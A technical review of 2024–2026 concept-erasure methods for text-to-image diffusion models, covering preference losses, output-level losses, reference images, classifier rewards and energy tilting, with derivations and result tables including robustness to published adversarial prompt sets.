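Park, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models*, introduced DUO, which trains on pairs of images. To erase nudity, they generated 256 images with Stable Diffusion 1.4 from the prompt "naked". They then made a clothed version of each with SDEdit, which adds noise to an image and denoises it under a different prompt. They added noise up to three quarters of the way through the schedule, then steered the denoising towards "dressed" and away from "naked".

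SDEdit keeps most of the pose and setting. Generating a new picture from a prompt with the offending word replaced often changes them, and the loss would then target the old background for erasure too. Park and colleagues checked the pairs with NudeNet and regenerated any that failed.

DUO treats each pair as a preference for the clothed picture $x^+$ over the nude one $x^-$. In the standard model of preferences, every picture has a reward $r$, and the probability of preferring $x^+$ is $\sigma(r(x^+)-r(x^-))$, where $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a technique from language-model training, avoids having to learn $r$ separately. It starts from the model that would maximise the reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the frozen model:

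$$p_{\text{new}}(x)\;\propto\;p_W(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

Solving for the reward gives $r(x)=\beta\log\frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_W(x)}$ plus a constant, and the constant cancels in the difference between two rewards. The edited model takes the place of $p_{\text{new}}$. Because a diffusion model's probabilities take too much computation, a bound over the denoising chain replaces each log-ratio with a change in squared error:

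$$g(x)=\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_{W+\Delta}(x_t,t)\rVert^2-\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_W(x_t,t)\rVert^2$$

$$L_{\text{pref}}=-\log\sigma\big(-\beta\,[\,g(x^+)-g(x^-)\,]\big)$$

A positive $g$ means that the edited model denoises the picture worse than the frozen one does. (The DUO paper has a plus sign inside the last bracket where this form has a minus, evidently a misprint. Patel and colleagues give the version above.)

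At the start of training both values of $g$ are zero, and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Suppose training lowers the error on the clothed picture by 0.001 and raises it on the nude one by 0.004. With $\beta=500$ the loss falls to $-\log\sigma(2.5)$, about 0.08, and the factor that scales the gradient falls from 0.5 to about 0.08, so further training on that pair changes little. With a larger $\beta$, training slows after a smaller change, which keeps the edited model closer to the original. When $\beta$ is close to zero, the loss is almost linear, and training keeps raising the error on nude pictures without slowing down. Park and colleagues found that this degraded the images.

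The loss can also fall while the edited model gets worse at both pictures, as long as it gets worse faster at the nude one. This may be part of the reason why $\beta$ alone didn't protect other content well enough. DUO adds an output-preserving term:

$$\lambda\,\lVert\epsilon_W(x_T)-\epsilon_{W+\Delta}(x_T)\rVert^2$$

The term applies only at the last time step because $x_T$ is pure noise and contains no nudity to protect. With a small $\beta$, images generated from COCO captions became unrecognisable without this term but remained plausible with it.

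DUO trains a LoRA and leaves the cross-attention layers unchanged, so that the edit depends as little as possible on the prompt's wording. Park and colleagues report that it stopped nearly 90% of nudity attacks, including Concept Inversion, which learns a new token embedding using the edited model's own gradients. Under Concept Inversion, however, the edited model produced corrupted images, which count as successful defences when scored by a nudity detector. At the setting Park and colleagues recommend for defending against such attacks, FID on COCO captions was 13.59, compared with 13.52 before the edit and 14.07 for ESD.

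Violence was harder to erase. Park and colleagues had to train separate LoRAs for blood, suffering, guns and horror and then merge them, and FID rose to 18.28 at one setting. They also warn that DUO, which erases a concept by its appearance, may affect other concepts that look very similar to the target. After erasing violence, they checked ketchup and strawberry jam because both look like blood.

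### DUO on few-step models

Patel and colleagues tested DUO on few-step models, which developers distil from ordinary diffusion models to generate a picture in two to eight steps. Some of these models compute the clean picture with a different formula, so the two errors are no longer proportional. Their method, CePU, keeps the preference loss but redefines $g$ as the squared distance between the clean pictures that the model predicts at two neighbouring noise levels, again relative to the frozen model.

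DUO and CePU both completely removed Angelina Jolie from DreamShaper-V8-LCM, a four-step model. Recognition of other celebrities fell from 68.0% to 26.2% with DUO and to 55.1% with CePU. The gap was much smaller for nudity on the same model, where NudeNet detections on adversarial and I2P prompts fell by 90.4% with DUO and 95.8% with CePU.

A clothed person is an obvious replacement for a nude one, but a church or a tench has no natural counterpart. For objects, CePU therefore drops $x^+$ from the preference loss and only pushes the model away from the target. A separate term keeps the model's predictions for retained classes close to the frozen model's. In tests that erased ten object classes one at a time, a classifier never detected the target, and average accuracy on the other classes fell from 62.2% to 60.9%.

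### A loss on the final output only

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Minimalist Concept Erasure in Generative Models*, run the whole sampler during training. They argue that matching predictions at every step changes the model more than necessary, since only the finished picture matters. With $x$ as the final output, $c$ as the target prompt and $r$ as a neutral prompt, they start from

$$\min_\Delta\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{W+\Delta}(\cdot\mid c)}\big[\log p_{W+\Delta}(c\mid x)\big]+\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_W(\cdot\mid r)\,\big\Vert\,p_{W+\Delta}(\cdot\mid r)\big)$$

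The first term makes it hard to tell from the image that the prompt asked for Van Gogh, and the second keeps the images for other prompts unchanged. Neither term can be computed directly.

Bayes' rule splits $\log p(c\mid x)$ into $\log p(x\mid c)-\log p(x)$ plus a constant. Zhang and colleagues assume that the edit barely changes the model's overall distribution of images, so they replace $p(x)$ with the frozen model's distribution for the empty prompt. The first term of the loss then becomes a KL divergence too, between the edited model's distribution for "Van Gogh" and the frozen model's distribution for the empty prompt.

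The next step brings in the starting noise $x_T$. Both models draw it from the same distribution, and the chain rule for KL divergence then implies that the divergence between the final outputs is at most the average divergence once the noise is fixed. In a flow model, fixing the noise fixes the output, $F(x_T,c)$. Two such outputs are single points, and the KL divergence between different points is infinite. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat each output as a narrow Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$, which turns the divergence into a squared distance divided by $2\sigma^2$. Without the constant, the loss is

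$$\lVert F_{W+\Delta}(x_T,c)-F_W(x_T,\varnothing)\rVert^2+\beta\,\lVert F_{W+\Delta}(x_T,r)-F_W(x_T,r)\rVert^2$$

This loss is stricter than the divergence it came from. An edited model could produce exactly the right distribution of ordinary paintings and still have a high loss, because both models must produce the same painting from the same noise. The width of the Gaussian is also an assumption, so the loss is better understood as a distance between outputs than as an estimate of the divergence. It requires no extra network to evaluate the pictures.

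### Gradients through the sampler

Reducing this loss requires backpropagating through every sampling step. Each step uses the same weights to predict a velocity, multiplies it by the step size, and adds the result to the current latent. The gradient is therefore a sum of contributions from all the steps, and the contribution from an early step passes back through all the later ones.

Backpropagation normally keeps a network's activations in memory until the backward pass. Over $N$ steps this takes roughly $N$ times the memory of one step, which is a serious problem for FLUX, with its 12 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues use step-wise gradient checkpointing, which stores only the latent after each step. During the backward pass, the program reruns one step from its stored latent, computes that step's gradient and discards the activations before moving to the previous step. Because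 the stored latents are small, peak memory stays almost constant as the number of steps grows.

Checkpointing requires extra computation because every step runs forwards twice. A backward pass usually takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass. On that basis, excluding the frozen model, a four-step picture takes the equivalent of 16 forward passes with checkpointing and 12 without. A 50-step picture would take 200 with checkpointing, compared with three for a loss that compares a single prediction. This helps explain why Zhang and colleagues worked mainly with FLUX.1 [schnell], which its developers distilled to need very few steps. Training took 400 updates on one H100 graphics card.

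They also argue that losses on every step give a noisier gradient and require storing every intermediate latent. The storage argument doesn't apply to Concept Ablation, which adds noise to a stored picture and compares one randomly chosen step.

### Masks and results

Minimalist Concept Erasure leaves the original weights unchanged and switches off some neurons, on the theory that an attacker will find removed connections harder to bypass than adjusted ones. Each neuron gets a mask value of 0 or 1. Because a binary mask has no gradient, training uses a continuous mask and rounds it at the end.

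The results depended on which layers were masked and which training prompts were used. Masking both the feed-forward and normalisation layers left nudity in 4% of pictures, with an FID of 41.3, compared with 58% and 65.3 when only the feed-forward layers were masked. Zhang and colleagues kept only training prompts that produced consistent backgrounds, and without this filter nudity remained in 28% of pictures. The filter may help because the loss weights a change in the background as heavily as an equally large change in the target.

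For other concepts, they compared their method with adapted versions of earlier ones. The first three columns show how often a vision-language model still found the concept.

| Method | Guns, knives and drugs (%) | Characters (%) | Art styles (%) | FID after erasing characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited FLUX | 100 | 100 | 37 | 40.4 |
| ESD | 78 | 81 | 4 | 46.9 |
| Concept Ablation | 90 | 11 | 8 | 96.5 |
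| Adversarial preservation | 81 | 80 | 20 | 42.1 |
| Minimalist Concept Erasure | 43 | 10 | 1 | 44.4 |

The result for characters is the most impressive, because Concept Ablation erased them about as well but badly damaged the model's other pictures. The result for styles is less informative, because the unedited model produced a recognisable style in only 37% of pictures.

Zhang and colleagues tested how well their erasure of nudity held up against adversarial prompts. On three sets of Ring-A-Bell prompts, attacks on their edited model succeeded 12% to 19% of the time, compared with 79% to 83% on the unedited model and 45% to 59% after ESD. With P4D's prompts the rate fell from 47% to 19%, and with MMA-Diffusion's from 9% to 0.4%. All of these prompts came from fixed, published lists. P4D can also search for prompts that work on the edited model itself, which would be a harder test. The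 main comparisons change the loss and add masks at the same time, so they don't show how much of the robustness comes from comparing final outputs.

### Reference images that show the target

The 2026 methods TICoE and VisualErase use reference images in opposite ways. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) introduced TICoE, which uses images that contain the target to specify more precisely what to erase. The unedited Stable Diffusion model generates 200 images from a prompt such as "a painting drawn by Van Gogh", and a classifier removes the poor ones. An encoder turns the images into features at several scales, and TICoE fuses these with a representation of the text.

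The text side uses many phrasings of the concept. If $e_1,\dots,e_N$ are their embeddings, each sample is a weighted average

$$e=\sum_i w_i e_i,\qquad w_i\ge 0,\quad \sum_i w_i=1$$

with random weights. This covers the space between the phrasings as well as the phrasings themselves. The cosine similarity between these samples and the target's embedding rose as the developers added phrasings and levelled off at about 30. That similarity compares embeddings of text, so it doesn't measure whether a finished picture resembles a reference image.

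The next table gives the share of pictures that still contained the target, first with ordinary prompts and then under two attacks. Co-Erasing is an earlier method that also combines text and images.

| Target | Method | Ordinary prompts (%) | UnlearnDiffAtk (%) | P4D (%) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | ESD | 2 | 16 | 26 | 30.4 |
| Van Gogh | Co-Erasing | 2 | 20 | 18 | 34.3 |
| Van Gogh | TICoE | 0 | 2 | 6 | 31.7 |
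| Nudity | ESD | 37 | 71 | 85 | 31.0 |
| Nudity | Co-Erasing | 18 | 56 | 56 | 36.6 |
| Nudity | TICoE | 8 | 42 | 40 | 32.8 |

The nudity rates include exposed feet, armpits and bellies, so they aren't comparable with rates from stricter tests.

The TICoE paper measured preservation by erasing "gun" and checking, with the same prompts for every method, how well the model still drew related concepts such as cameras and umbrellas. TICoE preserved 92.1% of the related content, TRCE 87.3%, ESD 60.3% and Co-Erasing 30.2%. These percentages are all multiples of 1/63, which suggests that the test used 63 images and that TICoE preserved three more than TRCE. With 100 reference images, TICoE's preservation fell to 74.6%. Training TICoE took 52 minutes, compared with 44 for ESD.

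### Reference images that show the replacement

In *VisualErase*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use reference images to specify what the edited model should draw instead of the erased concept. To erase Van Gogh's style, they took 100 pictures in that style and made ten realistic versions of each, using an image editor that followed the original's edges and depth. To erase Taylor Swift, they replaced her face in 50 pictures with a synthetic one. For nudity, they added clothes to 109 pictures.

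The researchers ran the image editors on their own hardware, partly because a commercial image service blocked edits to a photo of Swift. The same service generated new pictures from descriptions of the scenes, but it changed poses and backgrounds, which would have made the pairs useless for isolating her face.

Let $z_{\text{src}}$ be the latent of the Van Gogh picture and $z_{\text{ref}}$ that of its realistic version. Training adds noise $\epsilon$ to the first and asks for the noise prediction that would lead to the second:

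$$\epsilon^*=\frac{z_t-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z_{\text{ref}}}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}=\epsilon+\sqrt{\frac{\bar\alpha_t}{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\big(z_{\text{src}}-z_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The second form adds the difference between the two pictures to the real noise, so the sampler learns to remove Van Gogh's brushwork along with the noise. The proportionality from the start of the section makes the loss a squared distance between the estimated clean latent and $z_{\text{ref}}$, multiplied by $\bar\alpha_t/(1-\bar\alpha_t)$. This factor is 9 when $\bar\alpha_t=0.9$ and 1/9 when $\bar\alpha_t=0.1$, so nearly clean latents get the most weight.

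The full loss is

$$\tfrac12\lVert\epsilon_{W+\Delta}(z_t,c)-\epsilon^*\rVert^2+\tfrac12\lVert\epsilon_{W+\Delta}(z_t,\varnothing)-\epsilon^*\rVert^2+\lVert\epsilon_{W+\Delta}(z'_t,c')-\epsilon_W(z'_t,c')\rVert^2$$

The last part, the preservation term, uses a noisy version $z'_t$ of the realistic picture, with $c'$ chosen at random as either the original prompt or the empty one.

Hong and colleagues designed All but One to keep the empty-prompt prediction fixed, because the sampler uses it for every picture. VisualErase deliberately changes it on latents that contain the target. If training makes the prompted and empty-prompt predictions both equal to $\epsilon^*$, their difference is zero and guidance has nothing of Van Gogh to amplify. This change can harm other pictures, since FID rose from 14.0 to 22.0 without the preservation term, but only to 14.7 with it.

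In tests on Van Gogh, six attacks using prompts or embeddings never recovered the style after erasure with VisualErase. A learned embedding, the most effective of these attacks against AdvUnlearn, succeeded in 44% of cases against that method and 4% against STEREO. VisualErase also resisted TINA+, an attack by some of the same researchers that works from images instead of prompts. Training VisualErase took 14 minutes, compared with 30 for STEREO on the same hardware. However, Xiang and colleagues measured preservation only on COCO captions, not on similar styles such as Monet's.

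For nudity, the measured attack success rate depends on the detector. Xiang and colleagues considered NudeNet too quick to flag blurred or clothed bodies, so they combined it with a vision-language model under stricter rules. UnlearnDiffAtk never succeeded against VisualErase according to the combined detector, but it succeeded in 30.5% of cases according to NudeNet alone, which is worse than AdvUnlearn's 23.2%. On 83 calibration images, the combined detector produced no false positives but missed four of the 19 that showed nudity. The paper's examples support the complaint about NudeNet, but the combined detector missed too many nude images, about a fifth, to establish that the attack's success rate is zero.

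### What LPIPS would reward

DUO, Minimalist Concept Erasure and VisualErase all train on squared errors. LPIPS, which Zhang, Isola and colleagues introduced in 2018, should be closer to human judgement. The two pictures $x$ and $y$ go through the same image-recognition network, and LPIPS takes the features at several layers $l$:

$$\mathrm{LPIPS}(x,y)=\sum_l\frac{1}{H_lW_l}\sum_{i,j}\big\lVert w_l\odot\big(\hat f^{\,l}_{ij}(x)-\hat f^{\,l}_{ij}(y)\big)\big\rVert^2$$

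At each of the $H_l\times W_l$ positions in a layer, $\hat f$ is the list of feature values, scaled to length 1. The weights $w_l$ set how much each feature counts. Zhang and colleagues fitted them to people's judgements of which of two distorted image patches looked more like the original.

LPIPS averages over positions, so it measures how much of the picture changed and by how much, regardless of what the change was. As an example with invented numbers, suppose one layer has 64 positions.

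| Edit | Positions changed | Distance at each | LPIPS | Concept gone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gun disappears and the rest stays | 2 | 0.8 | 0.025 | Yes |
| Trees and clouds move, but the Van Gogh style stays | 48 | 0.5 | 0.375 | No |
| The style becomes photographic and the layout stays | 64 | 0.4 | 0.400 | Yes |

A loss that rewards distance from the original picture gives the failed edit 15 times as much credit as the successful removal of the gun. It also scores the failed edit almost as highly as a real change of style. (In a real network the deeper features cover large patches, so the gun would affect more than two positions, but the average would still dilute it.)

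A reference image solves part of the problem by specifying the direction of the change. If the reference is the same picture without the gun, moving the trees no longer lowers the loss. But leaving the gun in adds only 0.025 to the loss, and matching the texture of the wall behind it may lower the loss by more than removing the gun would. A squared error on latents averages over positions in the same way. That may be one reason why Minimalist Concept Erasure left guns, knives and drugs recognisable in 43% of pictures but art styles in only 1%. Zhang, Jin and colleagues also attribute the difficulty with these objects to their small size.

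When used for preservation, LPIPS penalises harmless changes of composition, as the integrity score does. It can also miss damage outside the compared images. After DUO erased Angelina Jolie, the LPIPS distance on prompts that named nobody was only 0.035, although most of the other celebrities had become unrecognisable.

A loss can instead compare whole-image embeddings, for example with $1-\cos(E(x),E(y))$, where $E$ is CLIP's image encoder and $y$ is a reference. This loss is less sensitive to changes in layout, but like a classifier loss, it depends on which features the encoder has learned to represent. S-GRACE uses cosine similarity in its adversarial search, but it compares text encodings rather than image embeddings.

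Very few erasure methods, if any, appear to train on LPIPS. DUO and CePU use it only for evaluation, as do Schioppa and colleagues for their integrity score. Minimalist Concept Erasure evaluates with SSIM, and VisualErase with FID and CLIP scores. The extra computation is a likely reason, since LPIPS requires a decoded image and the gradient therefore has to pass through the recognition network and the decoder before it reaches the sampler.

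## Classifier scores and rewards, 2024 to 2026

Erasure succeeds when no prompt leads to a picture of the target. Meng, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Dark Miner*, write this with a detector $\mathcal{D}_e$ that returns 1 if a picture contains the concept $e$ and 0 if it doesn't:

$$\text{for every prompt } c \text{ and every picture } x\sim p_{W+\Delta}(x\mid c):\quad \mathcal{D}_e(x)=0$$

A loss that matches noise predictions contains no detector, and it covers only the prompts that the developer chose. The total probability of generating the concept also depends on all the others:

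$$p(e)=\sum_c p(c)\,p(e\mid c)\;\le\;\max_c\,p(e\mid c)$$

Here $p(c)$ is how often users enter the prompt $c$. Suppose 99% of prompts never produce a Van Gogh after the edit, while the remaining 1%, such as "starry night painting", still produce one 80% of the time. The total is then 0.8%, but the worst prompt's rate is 80%. Meng and colleagues call the right-hand bound tight, although the two sides are equal only when every prompt is equally likely to produce the concept. The maximum is still worth reducing, because an attacker will use the worst prompt.

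Dark Miner reduces it in rounds. Each round searches for an embedding under which the model denoises pictures of the target well, and then trains the prediction for that embedding towards the frozen model's prediction for "a photo". Both steps use squared errors like those in adversarial training. Between them comes a check on finished pictures. Dark Miner generates a picture $x_c$ from the embedding and a reference picture $x_r$ from "a photo", and compares them with known pictures $x_e$ of the target, using CLIP's image encoder $E$:

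$$s(c)=\text{average over }x_e\text{ of }\cos\big(E(x_c)-E(x_r),\;E(x_e)-E(x_r)\big)$$

Subtracting the reference removes some of the similarity common to any two photographs. If $s(c)$ is below a threshold, the search no longer finds the concept, and training stops before it damages unrelated embeddings.

### Four uses for a score

In Dark Miner, the score only decides when to stop. A score can have much more influence on the weights than that.

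The most direct way to erase a style using a classifier is to compute the probability that a generated picture is a Van Gogh and backpropagate it to the diffusion model's weights. The gradient shows how to change each weight to lower that probability, but the classifier must be differentiable, and backpropagation takes a lot of memory, as it does for any loss on finished pictures.

Using a score as a reward requires only its value. The developer generates several pictures, scores them, and trains the model to make the denoising steps that produced the better ones more likely. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (Kumar, Deria and colleagues, 2026) uses a score in this way.

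*TILDE* (George, Murata and colleagues, 2026) uses an energy to describe the whole distribution the model should produce. Pictures with high energy should become rarer by a stated factor, and the rest should keep their relative frequencies. *TILDE* trains the model with a shortened version of the direct gradient.

Finally, a score can select the training examples or time steps for an existing erasure loss. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, 2026) uses a classifier to select starting noise, and SDErasure (2026) selects time steps.

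### Rewarding safe pictures in SafeDiffusion-R1

Kumar and colleagues wanted a reward that didn't require training a nudity detector. They used HPSv2, a CLIP-style model that predicts which generated pictures people prefer and embeds pictures and texts in a shared space. They embedded a few safe phrases, such as "a wholesome, PG-rated photo", and a few explicit ones, then averaged each set. The safety direction $v$ is the normalised difference between the two averages.

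If a prompt's embedding $z_T$ points away from $v$, the prompt counts as unsafe, and the reward uses a steered embedding in its place:

$$z_T'=\frac{z_T+\alpha v}{\lVert z_T+\alpha v\rVert},\qquad r=z_I\cdot z_T'$$

where $z_I$ is the embedding of the generated picture and $\alpha=0.5$. The generator itself still receives the original prompt.

As a two-dimensional example, let $v=(1,0)$ and put a request for a nude portrait at $(-0.6,0.8)$. Without steering, a nude portrait at the same point would get a reward of 1.00, and a clothed one at $(0,1)$ would get 0.80. Steering moves the request to about $(-0.12,0.99)$, so the nude portrait gets 0.87 and the clothed one 0.99. An unrelated picture would still score badly because much of the original request remains in $z_T'$.

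Training uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method from language-model training. For each prompt, the model generates a group of pictures, 16 in the main experiments. Each picture's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. In a group of four with rewards of 0.87, 0.87, 0.99 and 0.99, the advantages are −1, −1, 1 and 1. The sampler draws each denoising step from a Gaussian, so steps closer to the predicted mean are more probable.

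An update therefore moves the predicted mean $\mu$ towards the steps that led to good pictures and away from the steps that led to poor ones. This is a squared error again, but the reward determines its sign and weight. No gradient passes through HPSv2, so the method would also work with a yes-or-no judgement. A drawback of dividing by the standard deviation is that small differences in HPSv2 scores still produce full-sized advantages when all 16 pictures are already harmless.

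Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on more than 1,900 nudity prompts and 7,100 prompts about arrangements of objects. They counted exposed body parts on I2P with NudeNet and measured other inappropriate content with Q16, a CLIP-based classifier. The middle column below is the sum of their counts for breasts, genitals and buttocks, excluding feet, bellies and armpits.

| Model | All NudeNet detections | Breasts, genitals and buttocks | Inappropriate by Q16 (%) |
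|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 646 | 304 | 48.9 |
| ESD-u | 121 | 33 | 32.8 |
| Receler | 115 | 40 | 27.0 |
| AdvUnlearn | 23 | 2 | – |
| SafeDiffusion-R1 | 31 | 4 | 18.07 |
| SafeDiffusion-R1, unsafe anchors only | 15 | 3 | 33.43 |

The paper's abstract reports 15 detections and 18.07% inappropriate content in one sentence, but these figures come from different models. The stricter variant, which has no descriptions of safe pictures to steer towards, reached 15 detections but left much more inappropriate content of other kinds than the main version. Its rates for harassment and illegal activity were slightly higher than the unedited model's. Kumar and colleagues conclude that such strict suppression harms generalisation. The variant's advantage on nudity is also doubtful, because the drop from 31 detections to 15 is almost entirely in detections of feet, bellies and armpits.

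The effect on clean content depends on the measure. Accuracy on GenEval, which tests whether pictures contain the right objects in the right colours and positions, rose from 42.08% to 47.83%. Some of that gain comes from training on similar prompts, since accuracy reached only 44.12% when the model was trained on nudity prompts alone. FID on 3,000 COCO captions worsened from 37.35 to 52.28, while ESD scored 40.73. Kumar and colleagues attribute the worse FID to training on generated pictures, which differ from COCO's photographs.

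### TILDE's tilted distribution

A reward favours some pictures over others without specifying how often each should appear. George and colleagues specify this first. They look for the distribution closest to the frozen model's, in KL divergence, whose average energy stays below a limit. The energy $E(x)$ is high for pictures that show the target and zero for harmless ones. For a single prompt, the problem is

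$$\min_p\;\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{p_W(x)}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_x p(x)E(x)\le\delta$$

Add the constraint with a multiplier $\beta$, set the derivative with respect to each $p(x)$ to zero, and the result is

$$p_{\text{new}}(x)=\frac{p_W(x)\,e^{-\beta E(x)}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Take the prompt "a landscape", for which a model might produce three types of picture. Only Van Goghs have energy, with $E=1$, and the strength is $\beta=3$.

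| Type of picture | Before | Factor | Before × factor | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 0.50 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.70 |
| Monet | 0.20 | 1 | 0.200 | 0.28 |
| Van Gogh | 0.30 | 0.050 | 0.015 | 0.02 |

The third column of numbers adds up to 0.715, and dividing each of its entries by this total gives the last column. Photographs were 2.5 times as common as Monets before the edit, and they still are. The lost Van Goghs turn into photographs and Monets in those proportions, so the developer doesn't have to choose an anchor. Pure reward maximisation doesn't favour keeping these proportions, because a model that produces the same photograph for every landscape request also has zero energy.

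ESD's formula is a tilt as well, with the logarithm of its implicit classifier's probability as the energy, but it changes the balance among harmless pictures too. TILDE avoids this with a threshold. Its energy comes from the picture's average CLIP similarity $s$ to a few phrases such as "Van Gogh style":

$$E(x)=\begin{cases}0 & s\le\tau\\ \lambda\big(e^{\alpha(s-\tau)}-1\big) & s>\tau\end{cases}$$

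This practical energy includes the strength $\beta$ in $\lambda$. The remaining difficulty is that the energy describes finished pictures, while the model works on noisy latents. TILDE adapts a GFlowNet, a way of training a sampler to produce outcomes in proportion to given weights. Let $F_t(z_t)$ measure how much harmless probability the model can still reach from the latent $z_t$. Each edited step should then satisfy

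$$\frac{p_{W+\Delta}(z_{t-1}\mid z_t)}{p_W(z_{t-1}\mid z_t)}=\frac{F_{t-1}(z_{t-1})}{F_t(z_t)}$$

Multiplying these ratios along the chain cancels every intermediate $F$, which leaves the factor $e^{-E}$ for the final picture, up to a constant. Taking logarithms and then gradients with respect to $z_{t-1}$ removes the denominator. Because both steps are Gaussians with variance $\sigma_t^2$, the condition becomes

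$$\mu_{W+\Delta}=\mu_W+\sigma_t^2\,\nabla\log F_{t-1}(z_{t-1})$$

Training thus again matches the edited model's prediction to a shifted version of the frozen model's. The shift cannot be computed exactly, so TILDE approximates $\nabla\log F_t$ by $-\bar\alpha_t\nabla E(\hat x_0)$, where $\hat x_0$ is the clean image estimated in one step, and trains a small extra network to correct the error. The factor $\bar\alpha_t$ gives little weight to the early sampling steps, where the estimate is blurry. CLIP's gradient enters through $\nabla E(\hat x_0)$, which can be computed without backpropagating through the whole sampler.

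An experiment on the character Pikachu shows how much the threshold and the training method matter. A separate vision-language model evaluated the images, so CLIP was not used both to compute the energy and to evaluate the results.

| Training | Target erased | Related concepts kept | General concepts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| TILDE | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| TILDE without the threshold | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.49 |
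| Reward maximisation with TILDE's energy | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| TILDE with prompts for related concepts | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.88 |

Reward maximisation used the same score and erased Pikachu almost as well, but it ruined most other content. This result doesn't rule out rewards in general, because maximising a reward with a KL penalty towards the frozen model leads to the same tilted form, as in DUO's derivation. The KL penalty in SafeDiffusion-R1, according to its paper, guards against moving too far from the previous iteration, which slows the drift from the original model but doesn't limit the total drift.

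Across three styles (cartoon, Van Gogh and Monet), TILDE scored 0.88 for erasure, 0.76 for preserving related concepts and 0.84 for preserving general ones. Concept Ablation scored 0.86, 0.72 and 0.87, so its 2023 anchor loss nearly matches TILDE on styles. The erasure gap is larger for objects, where TILDE scored 0.97 and Concept Ablation 0.61, but Concept Ablation preserved related concepts better (0.91 against 0.72). The main experiments don't include adversarial prompts, so they don't measure how well the tilt resists attack.

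George and colleagues also report FADE, which estimates the symmetric KL divergence between the erased model and a model trained without the target. TILDE had the lowest value on styles, at 130, compared with 152 for Concept Ablation. Another method scored 150 even though it kept only 30% of general concepts and had an FID of 171.3, so a low FADE does not guarantee a usable model.

### Choosing noise and time steps

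Komaei Koma and colleagues use a classifier more narrowly. They noticed that an erased concept can return when only the starting noise changes. They gave edited models 200 nudity prompts, first with one fixed seed and then with 20 others. Among prompts that had looked safe with the fixed seed, nudity returned in 7% of pictures after ESD, 22% after MACE and 25% after either UCE or adversarial preservation. ESD's overall failure rate was similar with one seed (14.0%) and with 20 (12.75%), but a single safe picture was weak evidence that its prompt was safe. This is also a concern for Dark Miner, which checks only one picture from each mined embedding.

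Ordinary training picks starting noise at random, so most updates go to noise that no longer produces the concept. Adaptive Noise Sampling, the method in *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, generates 20 pictures with the current model and gives each a classifier score $a_i$ between 0 and 1. The weights are

$$w_i=\frac{a_i}{\frac{1}{20}\sum_j a_j+\gamma}$$

with $\gamma=0.0001$ to prevent division by zero. The four pictures with the highest weights go into the erasure loss. If two of the 20 pictures score 0.9 and the rest score 0, the mean is 0.09, so those two get a weight of about 10 and the others contribute nothing. Picking one picture at random would have found the concept only one time in ten.

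This is also a tilt, but towards the target, because it determines which pictures to train on, not which ones the finished model should produce. A stop-gradient keeps the classifier out of the gradient. An unchanged erasure loss, such as ESD's, then removes the concept.

Selecting the noise with NudeNet reduced the number of pictures, out of 4,000, that a different detector, Open-NSFW2, flagged. The count fell from 510 to 201 for ESD, from 1,142 to 638 for adversarial preservation, from 693 to 326 for Receler, and from 491 to 60 for ACE, a method that changes both the prompted and the unconditional prediction. Attack success rates against ESD also fell, from 76.35% to 23.28% for UnlearnDiffAtk and from 45.68% to 35.55% for Ring-A-Bell. On clean content, FID improved slightly for ESD (18.49 to 18.32) but worsened for adversarial preservation (16.70 to 17.75).

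The scan of 20 pictures takes about 44 seconds per step on an A100, and ESD's total training time rose from about four and a half hours to seven and a half. A version that picks the worst of four pictures needs much less compute and still reduced ESD's failures to 265.

The classifier doesn't need to be very accurate, because it only has to rank pictures. When Komaei Koma and colleagues added heavy random noise to the classifier's input, NudeNet's average confidence fell from 0.77 to 0.25, but ESD still ended with 308 failures instead of 510. However, a picture that the classifier misses completely gets a weight near zero, so it has almost no effect on training.

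SDErasure uses a score to choose which time steps to fine-tune, whereas MACE's developers chose a fixed range. Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, describe this score as a diffusion classifier, which needs no separate recognition network. Such a classifier adds noise to a picture, and the generator predicts that noise under the target prompt and again under the anchor prompt. The prompt with the smaller error fits the picture better. The generator distinguishes Van Gogh from an ordinary painting at the time steps where the two errors differ.

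### Fooling the classifier

Training can lower a classifier's score without removing the concept, partly because a classifier adds up many small pieces of evidence. A simple classifier might multiply each of 10,000 input values by a weight of 0.05 or −0.05 and add the results. Suppose a Van Gogh gets a total of 4, which corresponds to a probability of 98%. Changing every value by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the total subtracts 5 and reduces the probability to 27%, though a person would see the same painting. A generator that trains on the classifier's gradient can learn to add such a pattern to every image it produces.

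Rewards don't supply that gradient, but they can still favour images that score well because the score is flawed. Kumar and colleagues compared several rewards. In their results below, "Unsafe" is NudeNet's mean score on nudity prompts.

| Reward | Unsafe | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unedited model) | 0.99 | 27.07 | 90.91 |
| CLIP similarity, for safe prompts and against unsafe ones | 0.246 | 28.76 | 99.59 |
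| The same, with a penalty from a vision-language model | 0.151 | 28.44 | 103.40 |
| Negative CLIP similarity, unsafe prompts only | 0.018 | 23.31 | 167.49 |
| Steered similarity | 0.002 | 28.74 | 98.52 |

The model with the negative reward learned to produce blurred, structureless pictures that resemble no prompt at all. NudeNet ranks it second-best for safety.

Among these studies, this comparison also comes closest to swapping one image-level measure for another within the same training method. Every reward uses CLIP, with or without a vision-language model, and none measures similarity to a reference image or LPIPS distance. The prompts changed along with the rewards, since the negative reward had no ordinary prompts to keep the images coherent. The comparison therefore can't show whether a classifier score erases better than a reference image or a perceptual distance.

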